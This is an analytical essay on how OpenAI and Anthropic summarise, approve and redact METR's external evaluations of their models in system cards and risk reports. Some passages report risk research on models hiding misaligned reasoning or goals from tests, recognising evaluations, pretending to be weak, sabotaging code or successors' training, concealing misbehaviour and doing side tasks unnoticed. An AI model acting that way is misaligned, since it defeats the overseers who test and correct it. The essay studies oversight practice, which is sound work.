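METR and OpenAI published different counts after METR's 2025 review of the risk testing for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, even though a count should be harder to distort than a judgement.

To find out how dangerous the model could become if someone retrained it for harmful purposes, OpenAI did the retraining itself and tested the result. METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. According to METR, OpenAI indicated in its model card that it had incorporated nine of them, though METR's own table adds up to eight.

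| Type of recommendation | Implemented, high urgency | Implemented, all |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR classified one more recommendation as partly addressed. OpenAI probably counted it as incorporated, which would bring the total to nine. METR does not state this, and OpenAI may instead have counted a different recommendation that METR considered unfulfilled.

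In the partly addressed recommendation, METR had asked OpenAI to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards, and to justify using ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert level on OpenAI's three other biology tests but not on ProtocolQA. The recommendation was important because the result on that one test could therefore affect whether a model counted as High.

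OpenAI answered the question about ProtocolQA, explaining that the test measured an ability to detect errors, which the other tests did not measure. It did not publish the criteria, and told METR that it reached its decisions through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (fixed in advance) for biological and chemical risk, but it did not share them.

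The count of nine is defensible if "incorporating" a recommendation means doing something in response to it, as OpenAI did with the ninth. But a reader who sees "nine of 17" will assume that OpenAI carried out all nine, and METR still had concerns about the ninth. Including it also raises the total from just under half to just over half.

OpenAI implemented five of the six recommendations that METR considered most urgent and only three of the other eleven. This favours OpenAI, but neither total shows it. A developer with limited time would be sensible to choose this way, and METR had to confine itself to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

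OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and for more than two months the public had only OpenAI's count, until METR published its review on 23 October.

### A summary of a section the evaluator drafted

For Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, METR drafted the section on its own work, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, which METR (2026) also published on its website. Anthropic retold the findings in its own words in the card's executive summary and in the model's announcement, so readers can compare Anthropic's wording with text that METR approved.

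In the executive summary, Anthropic first gave its own determination about AI R&D: the model was far from able to substitute for the company's researchers and engineers, and internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic then added one sentence: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

METR had asked slightly different questions. It tried to assess whether Opus 5.5 would now "dramatically" accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It called its evaluation preliminary and said the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies.

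"Consistent with" is a cautious phrase, and it doesn't contradict METR's limit. If an evaluator finds no dramatic acceleration, the pace could still be 1.5 times the old one or, depending on what "dramatic" means, even slightly more than twice the old one. The finding would be consistent with Anthropic's determination but wouldn't confirm it. Many readers will miss this distinction, and Anthropic's sentence directly follows a statement about a specific threshold. Anthropic didn't name the evaluator there or include METR's disclaimer.

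An executive summary has to be short, and here the reader can turn to text that METR drafted and approved. That makes the omission less serious than a similar one by OpenAI, which wrote the only account of METR's work in the GPT-5.6 card. But METR's approval of the detailed section does not cover Anthropic's one-sentence version of it, unless METR reviewed that too.

Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is even shorter. In it, Anthropic wrote that external evaluators, including Frontier Design and METR, had tested the model before release. In the next sentence, it called Opus 5.5 the strongest model so far on Anthropic's own automated alignment test. A reader could easily infer that METR had confirmed this result, though Anthropic did not claim that. METR made clear in its own text that it did not try to assess the model's alignment.

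Other sections that METR drafted for Anthropic's cards contain the kind of detail that OpenAI cut. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) said its assessment relied mainly on background information and on what Anthropic had told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dated its observations and directed readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information. METR's answer on whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D began, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely".

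## Do evaluators approve the developer's summary, and what have they said about it?

In at least one case, an evaluator approved the published account of its work. METR drafted its section of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 and signed off on the final text. OpenAI gives evaluators less control. It says it shows them its summaries so that they can check the facts, but it keeps the final say, and its published terms give them no right to reject the wording. Much more is known about how developers review evaluators' reports, because METR's reports describe how OpenAI reviewed them.

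### OpenAI's approval of METR's reports

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its reports on GPT-5, gpt-oss, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. It attached a note on independence to each and said the review had not changed its conclusions.

| METR's report | Published | Changes METR has described | What METR said did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Three kinds of material removed | Conclusions, takeaways, tone |
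| gpt-oss | 23 October 2025 | One reference to an unpublished draft removed | Conclusions, takeaways |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | None | Conclusions, takeaways, tone |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | None | Conclusions, takeaways, tone |

For the last two reports, "None" means METR wrote that it had made no "other changes we considered problematic". It may still have made edits it thought harmless.

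Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the GPT-5 redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", and some context about an interim report that it sent OpenAI on 1 August, six days before publication. Sato wrote that the redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that it was reasonable for OpenAI to review a public report of this kind.

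METR described a similar checklist in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had sent OpenAI questions about things it could not check itself, such as whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning. METR published a table summarising OpenAI's answers, and said that it had received some further details and had not verified any of the statements.

METR also condenses what OpenAI tells it, and OpenAI can approve the result before it is published. METR wrote in its summary that OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. Readers can't tell from this wording whether OpenAI had looked for such evidence or had simply not come across any.

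The missing context about the interim report is harder to judge. It might have shown what METR told OpenAI while the company could still delay the release, or it might have been a note about scheduling.

METR made only one material edit to its gpt-oss post. It removed a reference to differences between OpenAI's published paper on the retraining experiments and an earlier draft that METR had seen as a reviewer, because OpenAI treats the content of such drafts as confidential. METR had mentioned the differences when explaining its main remaining criticism, that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for classifying a model as High capability.

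This is a normal rule in research. A company would show outsiders fewer drafts if it expected them to publish wording it had dropped. But readers might have learned from the comparison whether OpenAI had drafted clearer criteria and then cut them. METR kept the criticism and disclosed the edit in a footnote, so readers at least know that the two versions differed in a way METR considered relevant.

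These reviews happen quickly. METR learned on 12 November 2025 that a bug might have affected the version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was testing, and that it should ideally repeat its work. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November. If OpenAI wanted METR to check a summary of the findings before publication, someone had to write it, send it and get METR's answer within those five days.

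### How much METR's assurances cover

METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that it had "an informal understanding" with OpenAI that OpenAI would use the review to look for confidential information and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety or risk.

OpenAI describes its review more broadly, as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The difference is harmless if OpenAI only corrects a date or a model version's name, but it would matter if the two organisations disagreed about whether a statement was a fact or a judgement. METR's remark that GPT-5.6 Sol conceals misbehaviour, for example, is partly a description of what happened and partly an interpretation. An informal understanding offers little protection in such a dispute, especially if the people who reached it have left.

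OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from sharing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only conclusions based on public information. METR disclosed this restriction because it expected some readers to want to know.

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. Its worst-case estimate was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR concluded that the horizon would probably stay below 20 hours, a level it still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. It wrote that confidential information from OpenAI had made it more confident in this conclusion. OpenAI could presumably have blocked that part of the argument, but had no reason to, because the information was reassuring. Its legal right to do so would matter most when non-public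 information made a model look more dangerous.

The GPT-5.6 Sol report is a better test, and it gives good evidence that OpenAI doesn't use its review to remove everything unflattering. OpenAI approved the report with the remark about concealment included, although METR had based that remark partly on non-public incidents inside the company.

The published notes on independence can't show how often OpenAI has used its right to block a conclusion, because they appear only in reports that OpenAI approved and METR then published. If OpenAI had refused to approve a whole report, there might be no note. There is no evidence that this has happened to METR, but four approved reports are little guide to how OpenAI would treat a report it strongly disliked.

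METR similarly wrote that, because of OpenAI's legal right, readers should not take its evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public can rely on METR to provide. Sato said much the same about the GPT-5 report. METR still called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward" and said it supports trying out such arrangements without the extra friction of formal oversight.

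OpenAI has cited METR's assurance without the warning. In its survey answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI gave METR's GPT-5 report as an example of work that an evaluator had published after review. It wrote that METR believed "our redactions did not substantively change their conclusions", and quoted METR's statement that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone.

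OpenAI's paraphrase is slightly weaker than the sentence it quotes, because "did not substantively change" allows for small changes to the conclusions. This is probably loose wording, and it doesn't flatter OpenAI. In the same answer, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluators need its approval to publish results from before a model's release, but it did not mention that METR doesn't intend such reports as formal oversight.

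METR has since obtained better terms for at least one project. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the public report for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered all four companies. They received a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this "a meaningful improvement" on arrangements that had required approval, but it accepted an approval requirement again a few months later for GPT-5.6 Sol.

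### Do evaluators see the summary before publication?

In a summer 2025 survey, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shares any summary it plans to publish with the evaluator before release. In the next survey, it added that the purpose is "to confirm factual accuracy", and it repeated this to the Future of Life Institute in a July 2026 survey. If OpenAI always does this, evaluators saw the summaries in its recent cards before the public did.

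A check for factual accuracy can leave omissions uncorrected. METR could have read OpenAI's paragraph on GPT-5.6 Sol and found no false statement about its work, since METR did consider its measurement unreliable and did look at OpenAI's incident reports. The paragraph's main faults are that it omits the three estimates, the remark about concealment and the warning about future models. An evaluator asked only whether the text is accurate might not mention these omissions, or might mention them and find that OpenAI considers them outside the scope of the check.

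OpenAI reprinted the paragraph unchanged in the fuller card 13 days after the preview. METR may have been happy with it, OpenAI may have turned down METR's suggestions, or nobody may have asked METR a second time.

An evaluator may have more control over excerpts of its own writing than over OpenAI's summary of its findings. OpenAI says that its cards include excerpts "mutually agreed upon or written", which implies that an evaluator can refuse to have an excerpt used. ("Written" is unclear, but may refer to text that the two sides wrote together.) OpenAI marked no excerpts in its cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so readers can't tell which passages an evaluator agreed to and which it only checked for errors.

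Some caveats in the Astra card look as if an evaluator asked for them, such as Apollo Research's warning against taking its results as reassurance and the UK AI Security Institute's disclaimer about monitorability. A company has little to gain from volunteering either point. But OpenAI could have taken both from the evaluators' reports without showing anyone a draft of the card.

Evaluators could have approval rights that the public doesn't know about. One of the contract excerpts on OpenAI's page makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator that had negotiated a veto over its section of the card might need OpenAI's permission to say so.

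If evaluators could veto its summaries of their work, OpenAI could say so at any time, and doing so would make its system cards more credible. But in three surveys over about a year, it has described only an accuracy check. This suggests that evaluators usually have no veto, though an individual contract could include one.

Other developers have disclosed less about this. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind said that it publishes "high level summaries" of outside testing and has the final say over what goes into its model cards. It did not say whether it shows the summaries to evaluators. Anthropic selected two of the survey's options, which stated that it had written its own summary and that evaluators may publish independently after company review. It did not elaborate.

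These answers are weak evidence that evaluators never see a draft. The survey had no option for evaluators reviewing a company's summary, and OpenAI mentioned such reviews only in the space for comments, so the lack of a comment from another company means little. The July 2026 survey contains no sign that evaluators influence Anthropic's text, but in September Anthropic published a section that METR had drafted and approved. Either Anthropic's practice changed in between or the survey missed it.

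The strongest commitment in these surveys came from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In summer 2025 it reported that it had committed in advance to reprint an independent report in the model card without redactions. An evaluator has little need to approve a summary if the card includes its full report.

But Zhipu also selected the option for publishing reports after review and possible redaction, which is consistent with the first option only if different evaluators had different terms. It said it intended to share its model with evaluators but preferred not to name them, so nobody outside the company could ask them whether it had kept its promise. Zhipu's answers to the next survey no longer included the commitment.

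### What evaluators have said about the presentation of their findings

Sato made one of the few direct comparisons between an evaluator's report and a developer's account of it. In reply to a question about which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, he said it was GPT-5 Thinking and agreed that METR's report should have specified this. He added that the section on METR's work in OpenAI's system card was clearer on this point.

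Sato was praising a single detail in an informal comment, not assessing the section as a whole. Still, it shows that a developer can improve on an evaluator's text. OpenAI knows which version it supplied and writes for readers who need to know which product a result applies to. An evaluator that has spent weeks with one version may forget that outsiders don't know which one it was.

METR's gpt-oss post comes closest to a public correction. OpenAI counted nine adopted recommendations, but METR's table adds up to eight. METR never wrote that OpenAI's count was too high, so readers have to add up the table themselves to notice the difference. METR did say it hoped OpenAI would open its risk thresholds to outside scrutiny.

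If METR usually handles disagreements about summaries this way, a search for complaints would miss most of those disagreements. OpenAI may also have deserved the politeness. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed every urgent recommendation, so arguing over the total would have misled readers about how the review went.

Evaluators praise the access they were given more often than they praise the developer's summary. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reported that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, credited increased access, along with improved evaluation methods, for "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". She was complimenting OpenAI on the access it gave METR, not on its description of the results. She also said that the world was not on track to handle more capable models safely.

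METR can be blunt when it reviews a developer's own argument. In May 2026, it published an assessment of a section of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's mildness about system cards is therefore not simply a habit of avoiding public disagreement. It may not think a short paragraph in a card is worth disputing when its own report is available.

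METR's attitude is a poor guide to what other evaluators think, because their circumstances differ from METR's. Apollo Research and Irregular have published their own reports after OpenAI reviewed them, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio have also published work independently. So all four have had some opportunity to describe findings in their own words, though not for every model they tested.

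Government evaluators may also want to publish less than a developer would. OpenAI said in the same survey that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, citing some of the testing by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Detailed results about cyber attacks or biological weapons could help people who want to carry out such attacks. When a card contains only a short paragraph about a government's tests, the government may have requested that.

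### Why public complaints may be rare

Some evaluators may have few objections to developers' summaries. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to review outside reports for sensitive material. It also directs readers of its own reports to the system cards for additional discussion, which it probably wouldn't do if it thought the cards seriously misrepresented its work. Evaluators that publish their own reports also have less need to object to a summary, since anyone can compare the two.

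That explanation is much weaker for evaluators whose findings appear only in the card. Such an evaluator would have to reveal its findings to explain what OpenAI left out, and its contract may forbid that. OpenAI mentioned the evaluator's own report in only one of the 17 sections on outside testing in the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, the section on METR.

OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval if they run their tests independently on the released model. An evaluator that thought a card had misreported its score could repeat the test and publish the new result. But this doesn't work for findings that required special access. SecureBio, for example, tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual refusals and couldn't repeat that test as an ordinary customer. Under the contract excerpts, results from an unreleased version could stay confidential after launch.

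In an excerpt from its own confidentiality policy, METR also tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information, and to support any comments with public information only. It warns them against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because this reveals information by exclusion. An employee could compare a system card with METR's published report, but could not point out that the card had left out a finding from an unpublished draft.

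Some of this silence may be temporary. In one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. If the agreements for GPT-5 have the same term, evaluators may be able to speak more freely about it from the second half of 2027. Few people will still be deciding whether to use the model by then, but researchers could still learn how closely OpenAI's summary matched the evaluators' findings.

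One explanation is that evaluators depend on the companies whose systems they test. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. This affected how it designed the project, led it to set "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, and in some cases led it to leave out an unflattering claim. The companies had no right to approve the report, so these effects came from the relationship rather than a contract.

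METR lists 15 evaluation reports on its website and marks 12 of them as partnerships with developers. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without their involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, so it depends on developers more for access than for income. Without a developer's cooperation, it can't test a model before release or read the model's raw reasoning.

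Other evaluators may also have money at stake. In its July 2026 survey answers, OpenAI listed METR and the British and American government bodies as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it. It did not list Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular in either category, though it listed all three as having no governance ties. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators and says payment never depends on the results.

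Paying evaluators for skilled work is not improper, and a paid evaluator can still report bad news, as SecureBio did when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could substantially help some actors. But an evaluator that argues over the developer's summary has already delivered its findings, and would be risking its next contract over a few sentences in somebody else's document. Evaluators that take on deeper roles, such as the embedded assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026, will have even more to lose from a bad relationship.

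METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that evaluators may overestimate this risk. Four months after METR publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card that included a section it had invited METR to draft. But this is only one case. OpenAI or Google DeepMind might react differently, and Anthropic might treat a less prominent evaluator differently.

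## Can evaluators publish their own agreement and dissent, and what can the company remove?

Evaluators can publish their own agreement and dissent if the developer lets them. Since October 2025, METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, stating which of the company's claims it accepts and which it disputes. Anthropic has let METR publish unwelcome conclusions, although it had the right to block at least one of the reviews. But in METR's most detailed work at the company, published in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

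These reviews are the closest existing thing to a statement of agreement and dissent, but they cover risk reports, not system cards. A risk report is easier to review this way because Anthropic writes it as an argument, with separate claims and evidence for each. A system card is mostly a collection of results, so a reviewer would first have to work out what the company was claiming.

| Anthropic's report | What METR accepted | What METR disputed | Did Anthropic change its text? |
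|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 pilot, on sabotage | The risk is low | Whether Anthropic's tests would expose all misaligned reasoning | Yes, before publication |
| Claude Opus 4.6, on sabotage | The risk is very low but not negligible | Whether the model could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests | Yes, in a later version sent to METR, which expected a public update |
| February 2026, on automated R&D | The risk is very low | Whether Anthropic's evidence showed this | METR expected a public update |
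| August 2026, on automated R&D | The risk was low | Whether the models were still below an early warning threshold | No known change |

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic argued in its pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code or tampering with its successors' training data. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR broke this argument into 16 claims and graded the evidence, the reasoning and its own agreement. It agreed with 14 claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two.

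Those two claims were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. METR thought the model could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it never wrote out, which people reading its reasoning would miss. METR considered this unlikely in practice, and the possibility only slightly lowered its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion.

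METR also objected to individual steps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had said that Opus 4 was easy to jailbreak, and took this as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR replied that this was barely any evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic had also argued that a misaligned model would gain little from pretending to be weak, because the company would then use it less. METR thought a model might do so anyway, to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. A developer summarising the review in a paragraph would probably drop these points, but researchers can use them to see which parts of the argument need work.

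Anthropic changed its text in response to METR's review before anyone else saw it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The difference doesn't show how many corrections Anthropic made, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic settled others in conversation or in writing. Readers of the final review see less disagreement than METR originally had and can't tell which objections led Anthropic to revise its text.

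Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it had cut from its own report. METR could compare the full text with the public one, and judged the cuts by four criteria:

- what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much;
- whether METR accepted the reasons Anthropic gave in public;
- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's interest in transparency;
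- whether any cut affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report.

Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how one generation differed from another. It marked each cut where it occurred, so METR could assure readers that the rest of the text was complete. METR found the cuts reasonable, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the removed evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. Anthropic then added that it had given METR an estimate of how far it had scaled up the training, but did not publish the estimate.

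### Two versions of the same review

METR preserved its original objections to the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 by publishing two reviews, one of the version Anthropic sent on 11 February 2026 and one of a revised version from 3 March. METR recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. If METR had published only the later review, readers might have credited Anthropic with reasoning that METR had helped to improve.

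METR expected Anthropic to update its public report to resemble the March version in content, though perhaps not in wording. METR promised another review if the public text contained changes that materially affected its opinions. So when METR published its review, it was vouching for a document that readers might not yet have been able to see.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, is more critical than the pilot review. Of 15 claims, METR agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial, and it knew of some clearly misaligned but low-severity behaviour that the tests had missed. It also criticised Anthropic for relying mainly on a small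 survey of its own employees to show the limits of what the model could do without help.

METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Part of its agreement therefore rested on evidence that was not available when Anthropic released the model. A summary that said only "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be accurate, but it would make Anthropic's safety case at launch look stronger than METR found it.

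Anthropic made five cuts to the public version of its report. METR thought that publishing the missing passages would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much, although Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little harm. METR also disagreed with the reasons Anthropic gave for two of the cuts. Anthropic marked one passage as intellectual property although it contained none. METR called that passage commercially sensitive, which is still a reason to withhold it. Anthropic labeled another cut "public safety reasons", and METR would have added operational security. METR could make these small corrections only because it had read the missing text.

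The review also shows where private information changed METR's mind. METR was concerned that Anthropic's training environments might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned the environments for such incentives, and it privately gave METR further results, including that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Staff had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying, so METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

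Anthropic also told METR about methodological problems in an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model probably performed worse than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in the report's other experiments. A company summarising the same conversation could truthfully have mentioned only that METR was less worried.

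### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

In May 2026, METR wrote that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own evaluations also supported it and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

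Most of METR's criticism concerned another survey of Anthropic's staff. METR said the sample was small and the questions were too coarse, and its earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR added that the company had ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That possibility became the main question a few months later.

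METR again published two reviews, one of the original report and one that took account of changes Anthropic was expected to make. The second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. METR was able to publish this criticism twice, which is good evidence that Anthropic tolerates public dissent. But the dissent came about three months after the date of the report and concerned a model that was already on the market.

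### A factor of two

In its next risk report, which it had published by mid-August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Journalists repeated this claim. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast.

METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

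The public sentence reflected Anthropic's actual view that the factor was probably below two. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. By leaving out its own remark that the true factor might be higher, Anthropic made a close call sound settled. OpenAI's summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar fault, but anyone could compare that summary with METR's post. In August, only someone with access to Anthropic's private report could have noticed what the public sentence left out.

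Anthropic deserves some credit for the private wording now being public, because the company had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review.

The number matters because Anthropic has tied a threshold to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the rule. Cotra works at METR but not on this project. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI. This appears to be the early warning threshold that METR discusses.

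In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The dispute is therefore about the threshold, not about whether the models were dangerous.

METR's answer came about 12 weeks after the public report. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with the system card that called external testing "consistent with" the company's own determination about AI R&D. METR may not yet have formed its later opinion, but a reader in September could not have learned from that one-sentence summary that the question was so close. By early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic had written in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently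 meet" the threshold.

METR reviewed another part of the August report, on misalignment, under harsher terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to the company's feedback but changed no conclusions. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report, so Anthropic had comparatively little to remove.

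That review came out on 20 October, about two months after the report. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Claude's review of this risk assessment" in the misalignment chapter, so people who read the report when it came out could see a review by Anthropic's own model but not METR's.

### Approving facts instead of text

METR tried another way of handling non-public information in its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered four developers. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR sent the companies the final public draft to inform them, not to get their approval.

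Having a company approve the facts before METR finishes its text makes it harder for the company to use confidentiality as an excuse to protect its image. A company that approves a finished text can see which conclusion each fact supports, and may be more likely to call a fact confidential if the conclusion is embarrassing. When it approves the facts earlier, it can't be sure how METR will use them. This protection is only partial, because the private reports contained METR's analysis and a company could often guess.

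METR stated at the top of the public report that no company had redacted further information important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. This is useful because readers otherwise can't tell whether a gap in the evidence means that METR found nothing or that it couldn't publish what it found.

However, the statement covers only what the companies removed, not the unflattering claims that METR admitted leaving out to protect its working relationships. Even if the statement is completely accurate, the report could be milder than what METR's staff would have written with no relationships to protect, and a list of redactions would not show this.

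### The November 2026 assessment

METR has a page on how it works with AI companies on "projects that the public might rely on to understand risks". These projects are more ambitious than its reports on OpenAI's models, which it told readers not to treat as robust oversight. METR wants developers to support assessments of whether training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether a company's AI agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company. Its work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 addressed the last of these.

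METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Brinsa notes that they had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

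METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

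The main published conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. METR also disclosed that some of its own team did not share this view, though most did.

Anthropic let METR publish an analysis of the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. These scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other assumptions, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores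 understated its models' capabilities, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do.

METR was more confident that progress had accelerated because of information it could not publish. A reader who trusted only the published figures could reasonably conclude that progress had barely accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make publicly. If so, cuts meant to protect trade secrets also made the evidence for a worrying conclusion look weaker. There is no sign that Anthropic intended this. It did not remove the conclusion, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

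The largest gaps are in the evidence a reader would most want to check. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing most of it to AI. Mowshowitz regretted that the company had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. How alarming the finding is depends on whether AI is causing the speed-up and whether it will continue, and the public has METR's opinion on both questions but very little of the evidence.

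Cotra concluded from the published report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That conclusion is less secure than METR's estimate because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with an average over about a year and a half. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. METR may have addressed this problem in evidence that Anthropic removed, but outsiders can't check.

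### What a reader can learn from a redaction notice

METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR says this right comes from its approach to transparency, published in October 2026. In the November assessment, it went further by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and by describing some redactions where they mattered in the text. METR says these descriptions cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

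With the table, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask Anthropic for a particular piece of missing evidence instead of asking whether the company is hiding anything. Mowshowitz, who thought the redactions were acceptable in exchange for getting the report, suggested that Congress seek the full version.

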